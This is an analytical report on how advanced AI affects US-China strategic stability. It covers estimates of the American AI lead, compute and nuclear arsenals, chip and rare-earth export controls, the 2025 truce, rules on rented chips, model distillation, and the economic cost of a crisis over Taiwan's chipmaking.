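# Advanced AI and US-China Strategic Stability: Supply Chains, Incentives to Strike First and the Durability of the Truce

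## The AI lead, the nuclear balance and the meaning of strategic stability

The United States and China make almost all of the world's most capable AI systems, and both are nuclear powers. Since May 2025 they have kept a trade truce, a suspension of tariffs and export restrictions that rests on each side's ability to hurt the other. Analysts worry that AI could upset this balance if one country pulled far ahead, or if its rival merely expected it to. Judging whether they are right depends partly on things that can be measured today, such as the size of the American lead, and partly on guesses about AI systems that nobody has built.

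### The vocabulary of stability

Strategic stability is a condition in which neither rival gains by attacking first in a crisis or by rushing to build new arms. Many definitions include only the first part, about attacking first. Freymann (2026), in *AI and Strategic Stability*, ties the term to each side's belief that striking first would not improve its position. Beliefs matter because a state that wrongly thinks its forces are about to be destroyed is as dangerous as one that is right. Two states can each be safe from attack today and still race to build arms, because each fears what the other's next weapon could do. US-China competition in AI looks roughly like this now, since neither side has an obvious reason to attack but both are rushing to develop the technology.

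Strategic stability means that neither rival starts a war because it is afraid to wait. Stable rivals can still fight a deliberate war over core interests, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review.

Strategic stability between nuclear powers rests mostly on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Submarines at sea and missiles on mobile launchers are hard to find, so an attacker has to assume that some will survive. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that confidence in these forces shapes how a state uses AI. A government has little reason to automate early warning if it trusts its ability to retaliate, but it might do so if it fears losing its weapons in minutes. Whether AI could help an attacker find the hidden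 forces is a separate, technical dispute.

Preventive and preemptive attacks have different motives, though writers often use the two words interchangeably. A state launches a preventive attack because it expects its rival to be stronger later. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive, since Iraq had no bomb at the time. A state launches a preemptive attack because it believes its rival is about to strike. The usual example is Israel's attack on Egypt's air force in June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massed on the border. The two motives call for different remedies, because a hotline can reassure a government that mistakes an exercise for an attack but does little for one that correctly sees it is falling behind.

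Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people across nearly all of them. A decisive strategic advantage is enough superiority for one state to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. Much of the disagreement about AI and war is over whether AGI or superintelligence would give a state that advantage. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) traces the Biden administration's emphasis on denying China technology to the assumption that AGI was possible and that the consequences of China getting it first would be irreversible. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues instead that AI improves continuously and has no single threshold that confers a decisive advantage, let alone a permanent one.

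### How large the American lead is

The AI lead here means how far one country's best AI systems are ahead of the other's. As of late 2026, the best Chinese models are probably four to eight months behind the best American ones, and the gap seems to have grown during the autumn.

To estimate China's lag in months, evaluators run many models on the same tests and combine each model's results into one score. They then find when an American model first reached the score of today's best Chinese model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, has instructions to evaluate Chinese ones under the White House's AI Action Plan. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used this method and found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six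 months. On cyber tasks, it matched a US model from February, a lag of four months. A few months earlier, CAISI (2026) had estimated that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind.

The research institute Epoch AI uses a similar combined score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed on this index by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has measured the lag on cyber skills alone. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that open-weight models lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's later estimate, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is for GLM-5.2's successor.

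Some estimates of the lead are much smaller, and the smallest are the least well founded. The claim in The Cipher Brief that the lead has shrunk to two or three months is unsourced. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index declared the gap "effectively closed" at 2.7 percent, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026), but this is a difference in scores and cannot be read as time. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the underlying ratings of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so the percentage means very little, but a 39-point difference means that people prefer the leader's answer about 56 percent of the time. That is a small edge in everyday conversation, and it is weak evidence of either side's ability to do the hard technical work that would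 matter in a conflict.

The measured gap also depends on the test. On high-school competition mathematics, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 and the strongest US models all scored near or above 95 percent, which leaves little room for a gap to show. On a software test that CAISI had never published, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not. ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* reports that the gap between the leader and the best open model grew from 3 points to 12 when the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October 2026 to put 60 percent of the weight on private questions or hidden answers. The new version also gave more weight to long practical tasks, so tuning to public questions probably explains only part of the increase.

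Several of the popular figures compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer's service, rather than comparing countries. Most leading open models are Chinese, so the two comparisons overlap, but they are not the same. Epoch AI estimates that open models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla, which advocates for open models, calculated a lag of 4.4 months based on the length of task that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

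Even when analysts agree on the scores, converting a gap between them into months requires judgment. The four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on Epoch AI's index, but Epoch has also estimated that the frontier gains 14 points a year, which would make 8 points nearly seven months. Both conversions are legitimate. They differ because progress comes in jumps, so a score well below today's record may have been the record quite recently, while a trend line smooths out the jumps. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 reports both kinds of figure for this reason in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, and warns that a trend estimate depends on the choice of regression and hides real breaks.

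The most recent evidence points to a wider gap. In late October, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index. A month later, after Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, it was 18 points behind, at 47 to 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The same article suggests the lag could reach nine months if Chinese companies lose access to rented American chips and to distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Heffernan reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that a sixteenfold American advantage in training compute would by itself give a lead of about 13 months, but that distillation cuts this lead roughly in half. The original analysis would be a better source than Heffernan's summary, but it is plausible that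 distillation narrows the lead.

How much a six-month gap matters depends on how fast the frontier is moving, and a joint test of an earlier Kimi model in July 2026 gives some indication. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model was significantly less capable than the newest US models. When the evaluators asked each model to turn 41 known browser flaws into working attacks, the leading US models gained full control in 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The comparison excludes any models that companies on either side keep for internal use.

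### Compute, adoption and military use

The American lead in compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI, is much larger than its lead in the best models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. People often cite China's electricity generation, about twice that of the United States, as an offsetting strength, but Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that electricity is of limited use without advanced chips and that industry takes almost two-thirds of China's supply.

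China may well be ahead in adopting AI across its economy, though the indicators are mixed. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises the US Congress, argues that China's open models reinforce its industrial dominance. China accounted for 54 percent of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024, according to The Cipher Brief. Chinese companies had built seven of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes developers' requests to many models. But closed models took 96 percent of the revenue there in an earlier period, so heavy use has not brought in much revenue.

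Military use is the hardest to compare, since neither government has much incentive to disclose progress or constraints. Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that armed forces gain more from working a technology into training and doctrine than from inventing it. If so, a lead in models may not produce a military lead. According to The Cipher Brief's piece, the US military can take more than a year to certify a model, by which time a six-month lead would have ended. Cyber operations are the likely exception, because an operator can use a better model almost at once. The cyber figures are therefore probably more important than the general ones for assessing the risk of war.

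A state decides whether to race or attack based on what it believes about the lead, and those beliefs do not closely follow the measurements either. Qian observes that evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models behind, while people in Washington keep describing China as catching up or winning.

### The nuclear baseline

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that at the start of 2025 the United States had about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile, roughly 1,770 of them deployed, and China had about 600. In a report to Congress that December, the Pentagon said it expected China to have more than 1,000 by 2030.

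No treaty limits the American or Chinese nuclear arsenal. New START, which capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and China was never a party. Perry World House names China's build-up as one of the main obstacles to extending the treaty, because American officials doubted that their arsenal was enough against two large rivals. A conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement in May 2026, and in July China tested a missile in the Pacific, its third such test since the 1980s. The main US-China understanding on AI and nuclear weapons is a November 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

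China's motives for the build-up remain uncertain, and it could strengthen or weaken stability. A force of 1,000 warheads is harder to destroy in a first strike than one of 200, which should make Beijing less nervous in a crisis, but it also gives Washington a reason to expand its own arsenal. American plans for a large missile shield, the "Golden Dome", add to Beijing's fear of a first strike, because a shield that could stop the few missiles surviving such a strike would make it less dangerous to launch.

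### How AI could break the peace

Analysts describe how a contest over supply chains could escalate. Advanced AI needs chips, and the chip industry has many chokepoints, stages controlled by so few suppliers that being cut off from them does serious harm. The United States restricts chip sales through export controls, which ban the sale of specified goods abroad or require a license for it. China can withhold critical minerals, and JPMorganChase's analysts think US dependence on these minerals has made Washington reluctant to retaliate. Research summarized by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief* found China more vulnerable than the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. As AI becomes more valuable, denying a rival the inputs becomes more tempting and looks more threatening to that rival. The contest could turn military over Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips come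 from.

An uneven advance could also create incentives to strike first. If Beijing expected the United States to gain superintelligence soon, and with it a decisive strategic advantage, Washington could promise not to abuse its position, but nothing would hold it to the promise afterwards. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot be trusted to keep it once it has grown stronger. Beijing might then prefer a preventive attack, in the form of sabotage or worse, while it still had the means. AI could also prompt a preemptive attack if better sensors and cyber weapons led a government in a crisis to think that it was about to lose its nuclear forces.

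Finally, the truce could break down. It suspended tariffs and export restrictions but did not resolve the underlying disputes over technology and Taiwan's status. Both governments are also trying to depend less on each other. China's latest five-year plan prioritizes self-reliance in semiconductors, and the American AI Action Plan prioritizes securing supply chains. Each success weakens the other side's threats, which are what keep the truce in place. A sudden advance in AI could undermine the truce faster, by persuading one government that it no longer needs the deal or the other that it will get worse terms if it waits.

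The evidence for these claims is very uneven. Export bans and the shortages that followed have been observed. States have fought wars over expected shifts in power, though never over an expected advance in AI. The claim that superintelligence would give one state lasting dominance is speculation about systems that do not yet exist. Formal models and crisis exercises that start from this claim cannot show that it is true.

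## Observed supply-chain pressure: chips, rare earths and access to AI models

Supply chains are the one area where US-China rivalry over AI has already done visible economic damage. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and China has restricted exports of a growing list of industrial minerals since 2023. The dispute escalated in autumn 2025, but both governments backed off before their most severe threats took effect. Washington has since turned its attention to rented computing power, while American companies are trying to stop Chinese developers from copying their models.

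### The chokepoints

The United States and its allies control the machinery and expertise behind advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits onto silicon. Three companies sell most chip-design software. Nvidia, an American company, designs the AI chips that most developers prefer, and TSMC makes them, mostly in Taiwan. Washington cannot restrict all of these supplies alone. The consultant Paul Triolo writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that the American controls of October 2022 drew in Japan and the Netherlands against their will, and that both countries were still resisting parts of the controls in 2025.

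China's strength is in processed minerals, above all the rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Manufacturers use some of them to make small, powerful magnets for car motors, robots and weapons. The mineral shares below come from the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks* (2026), except for the last row, which comes from a separate IEA risk assessment.

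| Stage | Who controls it | Approximate share of world supply |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
| Chip design software | Synopsys and Cadence (US), Siemens EDA (German-owned) | 75% |
| Mining of magnet rare earths | China | 60% |
| Refining of magnet rare earths | China | over 90% |
| Permanent magnets | China | almost 95% |
| Refining of gallium, graphite and manganese | China | over 90% |

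China's control of the rare-earth supply chain is weakest in mining and strongest in magnets. A new mine elsewhere does little good if its ore still has to go to China for refining. The IEA expects existing and announced projects outside China to meet about half of the outside world's mining needs by 2035, a quarter of its refining needs and less than a fifth of its demand for magnets. Closing the gap would cost about $60 billion over ten years. That is a small sum for the AI industry, in which four American technology companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, according to Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow who testified to Congress that April. Equipment and skills are harder to find than money. The IEA found only one supplier outside China of the equipment for an important step in making high-performance magnets, and its prices are reportedly more than ten times higher.

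China's dependence on American chips seems to be shrinking faster. Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, according to figures that Chan cites, whereas Nvidia alone had held 90 percent or more of the market before 2023. The 41 percent share overstates China's self-sufficiency, since Chinese chips are slower and Beijing has pushed buyers toward them. By November 2025, Beijing had barred its largest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). Chinese factories have no EUV machines, so they make advanced chips by using older machines to pattern the same layer several times, which spoils more chips and raises the cost of each one. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, but Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away.

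### The exchange of autumn 2025

Both governments had used export controls as leverage earlier in the year. In April 2025, as Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring licenses for exports of seven rare earths, and some carmakers outside China had to cut or halt production. In late May, Washington told the three design-software companies to stop selling to China without a license. It withdrew the order in early July, after China agreed to release more rare earths.

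The autumn round began on September 29, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, expanded its Entity List restrictions. Companies on this list need a license to buy controlled American goods, which BIS usually refuses. The restrictions had covered only companies BIS named, so a listed company could buy through an unlisted subsidiary. BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) that they would now also cover any company at least half owned by listed firms. The rule took effect immediately, with some exceptions for up to 60 days.

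On October 9, China issued licensing rules that took a very similar approach. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) would require foreign companies to get a Chinese license to export certain magnets, magnet parts and chipmaking materials if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the item's value. A Japanese motor part worth $1,000 would have needed a license if it contained $1 worth of those rare earths. The ministry would in principle refuse licenses to foreign military users and to subsidiaries at least half owned by a company on China's own control lists. It would decide case by case on items for making advanced chips and for AI research with potential military uses. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* describes this as the first time China had applied its export controls to trade between other countries.

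Trump responded the next day by announcing an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods from November 1, along with export controls on "any and all critical software". Fortune (2025) calculated that the total tariff would reach 130 percent, close to the 145 percent of that April.

On October 30, Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to suspend most of these measures. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the United States cut its tariffs by ten percentage points and suspended the subsidiary rule for a year. China suspended the October 9 controls, promised general licenses for several minerals, dropped its retaliatory tariffs and agreed to buy American soybeans. China's suspension took effect on November 7 and the American one on November 10, according to Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025). The subsidiary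 rule had been in force for six weeks. The 100 percent tariff never took effect, and neither did the most far-reaching parts of the Chinese notice, which were due to start on December 1.

### Who could hurt whom, and why both stopped

China could have done serious harm within weeks. China-US Focus quotes a Toyota purchasing executive as saying that the restrictions could shut down the entire car industry in two months. Earlier restrictions had already run down American stockpiles. The harm would have come mainly from missing parts, because a factory cannot finish a car without its magnets. Higher prices would matter very little, since the IEA calculates that tripling the price of rare earths would add only 0.1 percent to the cost of a car.

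The IEA also estimates that fully implementing the October controls would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. This is the value of output that depends on the materials. The actual loss would probably be much smaller, because China might grant many licenses and manufacturers would save scarce magnets for their most valuable products.

American chip controls work more slowly, partly because companies can keep using the chips they already own. Chinese developers also found ways around the controls. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported in mid-2025 that about $1 billion of banned chips had entered China since April. It found that shortages hurt companies' ability to serve users more than their ability to train models. Domestic chips were not yet a full substitute, and DeepSeek postponed a model that year after failing to train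 it on Huawei chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). The controls hurt Chinese AI companies but did not threaten to stop a major industry within two months. The threatened tariff and software ban would have worked faster, though the tariff would also have hurt American importers.

Analysts give several reasons why both sides stopped. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Between Tactical Easing and Strategic Confrontation* argues that Trump wanted to calm markets and reassure Midwestern voters, while Beijing wanted stable conditions in which to restructure its economy. OSW (2025), a think tank in Warsaw, stresses the pressure that the coming rare-earth rules put on the White House. Zichen Wang, a researcher in Beijing, told Domino Theory that China's rare earths now balance America's chips in a form of mutual deterrence. These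 explanations are compatible, but in each case the analysts are inferring motives from outside. OSW's seems the best explanation of why the US stopped, because the rare-earth threat was fast-acting and hard to work around.

The White House called the deal a massive victory, but most outside analysts thought China had done better. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) argues that Xi won a tariff cut and the suspension of the subsidiary rule without giving up anything meaningful. It expects Beijing to conclude that it should retaliate even harder next time. Asia Society's *Asia ASAP* similarly observes that Beijing insisted on getting something in return for every concession. The terms of the deal mostly support this view. China's largest concession was to suspend rules it had announced three weeks earlier, and the 25 million metric tons of soybeans a year that it promised to buy is close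 to what it bought in 2024.

The deal also restored less trade than the White House expected when it described China's general licenses as the de facto removal of controls dating back to 2023. In the first half of 2026, China's rare-earth exports to the United States were about 20 percent below their 2022–24 average, according to customs data in 24tv.ua's *Торгова війна на паузі* (2026). Slow licensing is one possible cause, but the customs totals could also reflect weaker orders. In April 2026, European buyers were paying about five times the Chinese price for gallium and for two of the rare earths used in magnets. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still urging China to "fully and immediately" keep its Busan commitments, according to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026).

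### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could apparently rent the best American chips, which they could not legally buy. US rules from October 2023 banned exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for" a Chinese company, but did not clearly cover a data center in Malaysia that kept the chips and sold computing time to customers in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips as a result.

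A BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts this practice. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a license for advanced chips if they know the receiving data center provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (calculations per second, weighted by their precision), or about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024 on chips of similar speed, so a company with 750 of them would need around five months to repeat that run. Today's flagship models need much more computing power, so the rule leaves room for smaller experiments but not for training a competitive new model.

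The rule also covers chips already installed in a data center, if the data center starts using them for Chinese customers above the threshold. Operators that were already doing so have until February 17, 2027 to get permission, and BIS will consider each request individually. Shipments of advanced chips to Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries now need licenses too, with some exceptions for American companies. How much the rule hurts China will depend heavily on how many licenses BIS grants.

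The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now says that renting such capacity to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. It had also lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress that would extend export controls to remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the authority. A company that sued could cite both the earlier advice and the lobbying. The government was also divided. In its own announcement, BIS attributed the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. If Congress passed the bill, the policy would be harder to overturn in court and harder for a president to trade away in negotiations with Beijing.

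### Distillation

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, gives Chinese developers some of the benefit of American compute without the chips. Companies routinely distill their own models. The dispute is over developers who distill a competitor's model without permission, often through networks of accounts that hide who is using it.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI has linked a similar effort to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot says its Kimi K3 model improved because of architectural changes. The American companies compete with those they accuse, and outsiders cannot easily check the attribution. But The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*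 (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, supports part of the accusation. One source said Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to use.

Chan's testimony helps correct the idea that Chinese AI is mostly copied. He thinks distillation is a serious problem that governments and companies should prevent, but that it can improve a model only so much. Chinese laboratories have also published real innovations, especially in getting more out of limited compute.

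American companies have led this effort by blocking accounts and sharing information with each other. As of June 2026, the US government had done less. No Chinese AI developer had faced new US sanctions since 2024, according to *Red Lines*, a Center for a New American Security report (Remler, 2026).

### The effect on Chinese laboratories

Moonshot appears to be the most exposed of the leading Chinese laboratories, because it rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers. It has released a major model about every six months: Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. According to the Reuters report, the company expects this interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all overseas computing. One source thought Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. Moonshot has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, is looking for capacity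 in Europe, and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

Z.ai was already behind schedule on GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November 2026. One of the Reuters sources partly blamed better safeguards against distillation for the delay, and said the new chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which is a quarter of the size and, the company says, performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

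Chan explains in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking distillation mainly slows post-training, the stage that refines a finished model for particular tasks. Limits on rented chips mainly hurt pretraining, the long and expensive run that gives a new model its basic abilities. This suggests that updates to existing models will slow first and most of the damage from the chip rule will appear in 2027.

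These forecasts rest on a few anonymous sources, and the longest delay assumes a complete cutoff, which BIS has not imposed. A six-month delay at Moonshot would not add six months to the American lead, because the lead depends on China's best model, whoever makes it. Triolo told VOA that Alibaba also relies heavily on overseas data centers but that other developers train on a mix of Nvidia and domestic chips. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term but China to become less vulnerable to this kind of pressure over time.

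### Four routes from uneven AI to disruption

The most direct route is for the leader to stay ahead by denying its rival inputs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in a 2024 essay that Triolo quotes. Amodei argued that a coalition of democracies should seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, partly by blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips, and then offer to share the benefits with countries that stopped competing. Triolo argues that this strategy invites war. If Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI using chips from Taiwan, he writes, it might take action against Taiwan that it would not otherwise consider. The denial is well documented, but Beijing has not reacted as Triolo fears, and the American lead is still only months.

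The country under pressure can also retaliate through its own chokepoints. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which each American restriction leads China to look for more leverage, potentially including in the Taiwan Strait. Much as this account describes, each side escalated within days in the autumn of 2025, but the exchange stayed economic and ended in a deal within about a month.

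Events in November 2026 are a partial counterexample. OSW had predicted in 2025 that Beijing would treat further American offensive measures as a violation of the truce. But five days after the rule on rented chips took effect, China extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The extension lasts only until January 27, 2027, and the pause on the October 2025 controls ends on January 10. Beijing may be waiting to see how strictly BIS enforces the rule.

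Trade data can show how much a country depends on its rival and what a cutoff would cost, but not whether this kind of retaliation would lead to war. The same dependence could make a government cautious or desperate, and the data do not show how much economic damage it would accept before using force. Every round of retaliation so far has also taken place while neither government had good reason to believe that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. A government that did believe this might give much less weight to losses in industries such as carmaking.

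AI or automation could also free one side from its dependence, which would weaken the mutual deterrence that Wang describes. Chan and Trivium China (2025), a consultancy, both expect Beijing to keep reducing its exposure, but neither argues that a less exposed China would be more willing to fight. So far, China is becoming less dependent mainly because of state funding, new factories and American pressure, rather than AI. On the American side, the IEA reports growing venture investment in AI for finding minerals, but better prospecting does not help much when the bottleneck is refining and magnets. An AI system that designed good magnets without rare earths, or automated the difficult parts of chipmaking, would matter far more. No such breakthrough has yet changed either country's position.

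Finally, AI-assisted cyberattacks could disrupt the ports, railways and software that move goods. Remler argues that Chinese AI systems are already powering cyber campaigns against American infrastructure. He does not single out freight, but there is good reason to think it is vulnerable. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which Western governments attributed to Russia, spread to the shipping company Maersk and cost it up to $300 million, without any help from AI. In February 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had gained access to transportation, energy and water networks, apparently to be ready to disrupt them in a crisis. AI could make such attacks faster and let more attackers carry them out. An attack like this could also be more dangerous than an export ban, because the victim might not know who was responsible or whether a military attack was about to follow.

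### Whether controls buy safety or provoke conflict

The argument for controls is that they delay a hostile government's access to a dangerous technology. Remler argues that no Chinese company can legally or politically refuse the Communist Party, so a capable civilian model is also available to the army and the security services. Chan is more skeptical of controls but agrees that they have slowed Chinese AI in the near term and that the United States should keep using them selectively. The Reuters reporting on Moonshot and Z.ai suggests that the controls still work.

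Triolo wrote in 2025 that the companies making China's most advanced models were civilian and had little or no connection to the military. Remler's concern is what Beijing could order those companies to do, so the two disagree less than they first appear to. Triolo's stronger objection is that controls achieve little relative to their risks. He argues that they push China to build its own chip industry, block cooperation on AI safety, and signal to Beijing that Washington sees AI as a contest with one winner. Chan also thinks controls may speed up China's chip development.

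Remler also argues that Washington should judge Chinese models by what they can do, regardless of the size of the American lead. A model that can run a cyber campaign on its own is dangerous even if an American model is better. On this view, if controls only preserve the American lead, they delay the danger by some months, and their value depends on what the United States does in that time, such as securing its infrastructure.

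Much of the disagreement over export controls is about whether AGI will arrive before China can make enough good chips of its own. If AGI is decades away, the controls will mostly have helped to create a Chinese chip industry that Washington cannot cut off. If it is two or three years away, they will limit China when a lead matters most. Beijing would then also have the strongest reason to retaliate, and it could do so by restricting rare earth supplies as long as China still refines more than 90 percent of the world's total.

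## Taiwan: economic estimates and scenarios of a crisis over chips

Taiwan links the contest over supply chains to the fear of a first strike because it makes most of the chips behind the American lead in AI and Beijing claims it as Chinese territory. China could slow American AI by cutting off those chips, but that would probably take a blockade or an invasion, either of which could start a war between two nuclear powers. Economists have estimated what such a crisis would cost. It is harder to judge whether AI makes one more likely, because that depends on what Chinese leaders believe about AI, which outsiders mostly have to guess.

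### How much of the supply is in Taiwan

Taiwan has 62 percent of the world's capacity to make the most advanced logic chips, the kind that do calculations, according to Bloomberg Economics (2026). Other estimates are much higher. *Silicon Triangle* (Schell, Diamond and Ellis) puts the share at more than 90 percent, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said 97. The figures probably differ because some are older and because a broad definition of "advanced" includes more of the chips that Samsung and Intel make outside Taiwan. The higher figures are closer to the truth for AI. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) describes TSMC as the only company making chips at the scale and precision that frontier AI requires, and most of TSMC's factories are in Taiwan.

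TSMC's factories in Arizona are the most promising replacement. Chipmakers label their processes in nanometers (nm), with lower numbers for newer ones. The first Arizona factory has made 4nm chips since late 2024, and the share of its chips that work is now as large as in Taiwan, according to TrendForce. The second should begin volume production of 3nm chips in the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that TSMC will start moving equipment into the third in September 2027. On a similar schedule, the third would be producing in 2028. TSMC began building a fifth factory on December 4, 2026, but has not said when it will open. The company now plans to invest $265 billion in Arizona.

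Even so, Taiwan will dominate advanced chipmaking for years. TSMC's chief executive expects Arizona to have about 30 percent of the company's capacity for 2nm and newer chips once the complex is finished, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*. The Taiwanese economist Lien Hsien-ming expects the American share of TSMC's most advanced production to be below 15 percent in 2029, according to IntelliNews' *Limited shift of TSMC's advanced chips to US expected* (2026). He said this before TSMC added $100 billion to its Arizona plans in July, but shortages of construction workers and infrastructure also limit expansion, according to Mail.ru's *TSMC вложит еще $100 млрд в заводы в США*, which summarizes a Reuters report. TSMC is also building 13 more factories in Taiwan, where it will keep introducing its newest processes first.

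AI chips made in Arizona may also be unusable without Taiwan, because they have to be joined to other chips in a step called packaging. As of early 2026, Nvidia's Arizona-made chips had to go to Taiwan for this step, according to Mickle's New York Times investigation, *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*. TSMC has started preparing a packaging plant in Arizona, but until it or another company can package chips at scale in the United States, a blockade of Taiwan would also hold up much of Arizona's output.

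Japan and mainland China are further from replacing Taiwan. TSMC's first Japanese factory makes older types of chips, mainly for cars and cameras. Rapidus, which the Japanese government backs, aims to mass-produce 2nm chips from 2027 but has no record of making chips in volume. Besides having no EUV machines, mainland factories lack equipment and know-how for advanced packaging, according to an opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026). Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought in 2025 that the United States was unlikely to gain meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030, and that still looks right.

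### What a blockade or a war would cost

Bloomberg Economics has published the most detailed recent estimates. The consulting firm McKinsey produced another estimate in 2022, in a confidential report for the Semiconductor Industry Association that Mickle describes. The table gives the estimated loss of economic output, and Bloomberg's figures cover the first year.

| Scenario | World | China | United States | Taiwan |
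|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade (Bloomberg) | 5.3% | 8.9% | 3.2% | 12.5% |
| US-China war over Taiwan (Bloomberg) | 9.6% | 11% | 6.6% | 40% |
| Loss of Taiwan's chips (McKinsey) | not reported | 16% | 11% | not reported |

Bloomberg estimates that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion. It assumed Taiwan's 40 percent loss, based on losses in other modern wars, rather than calculating it with its model.

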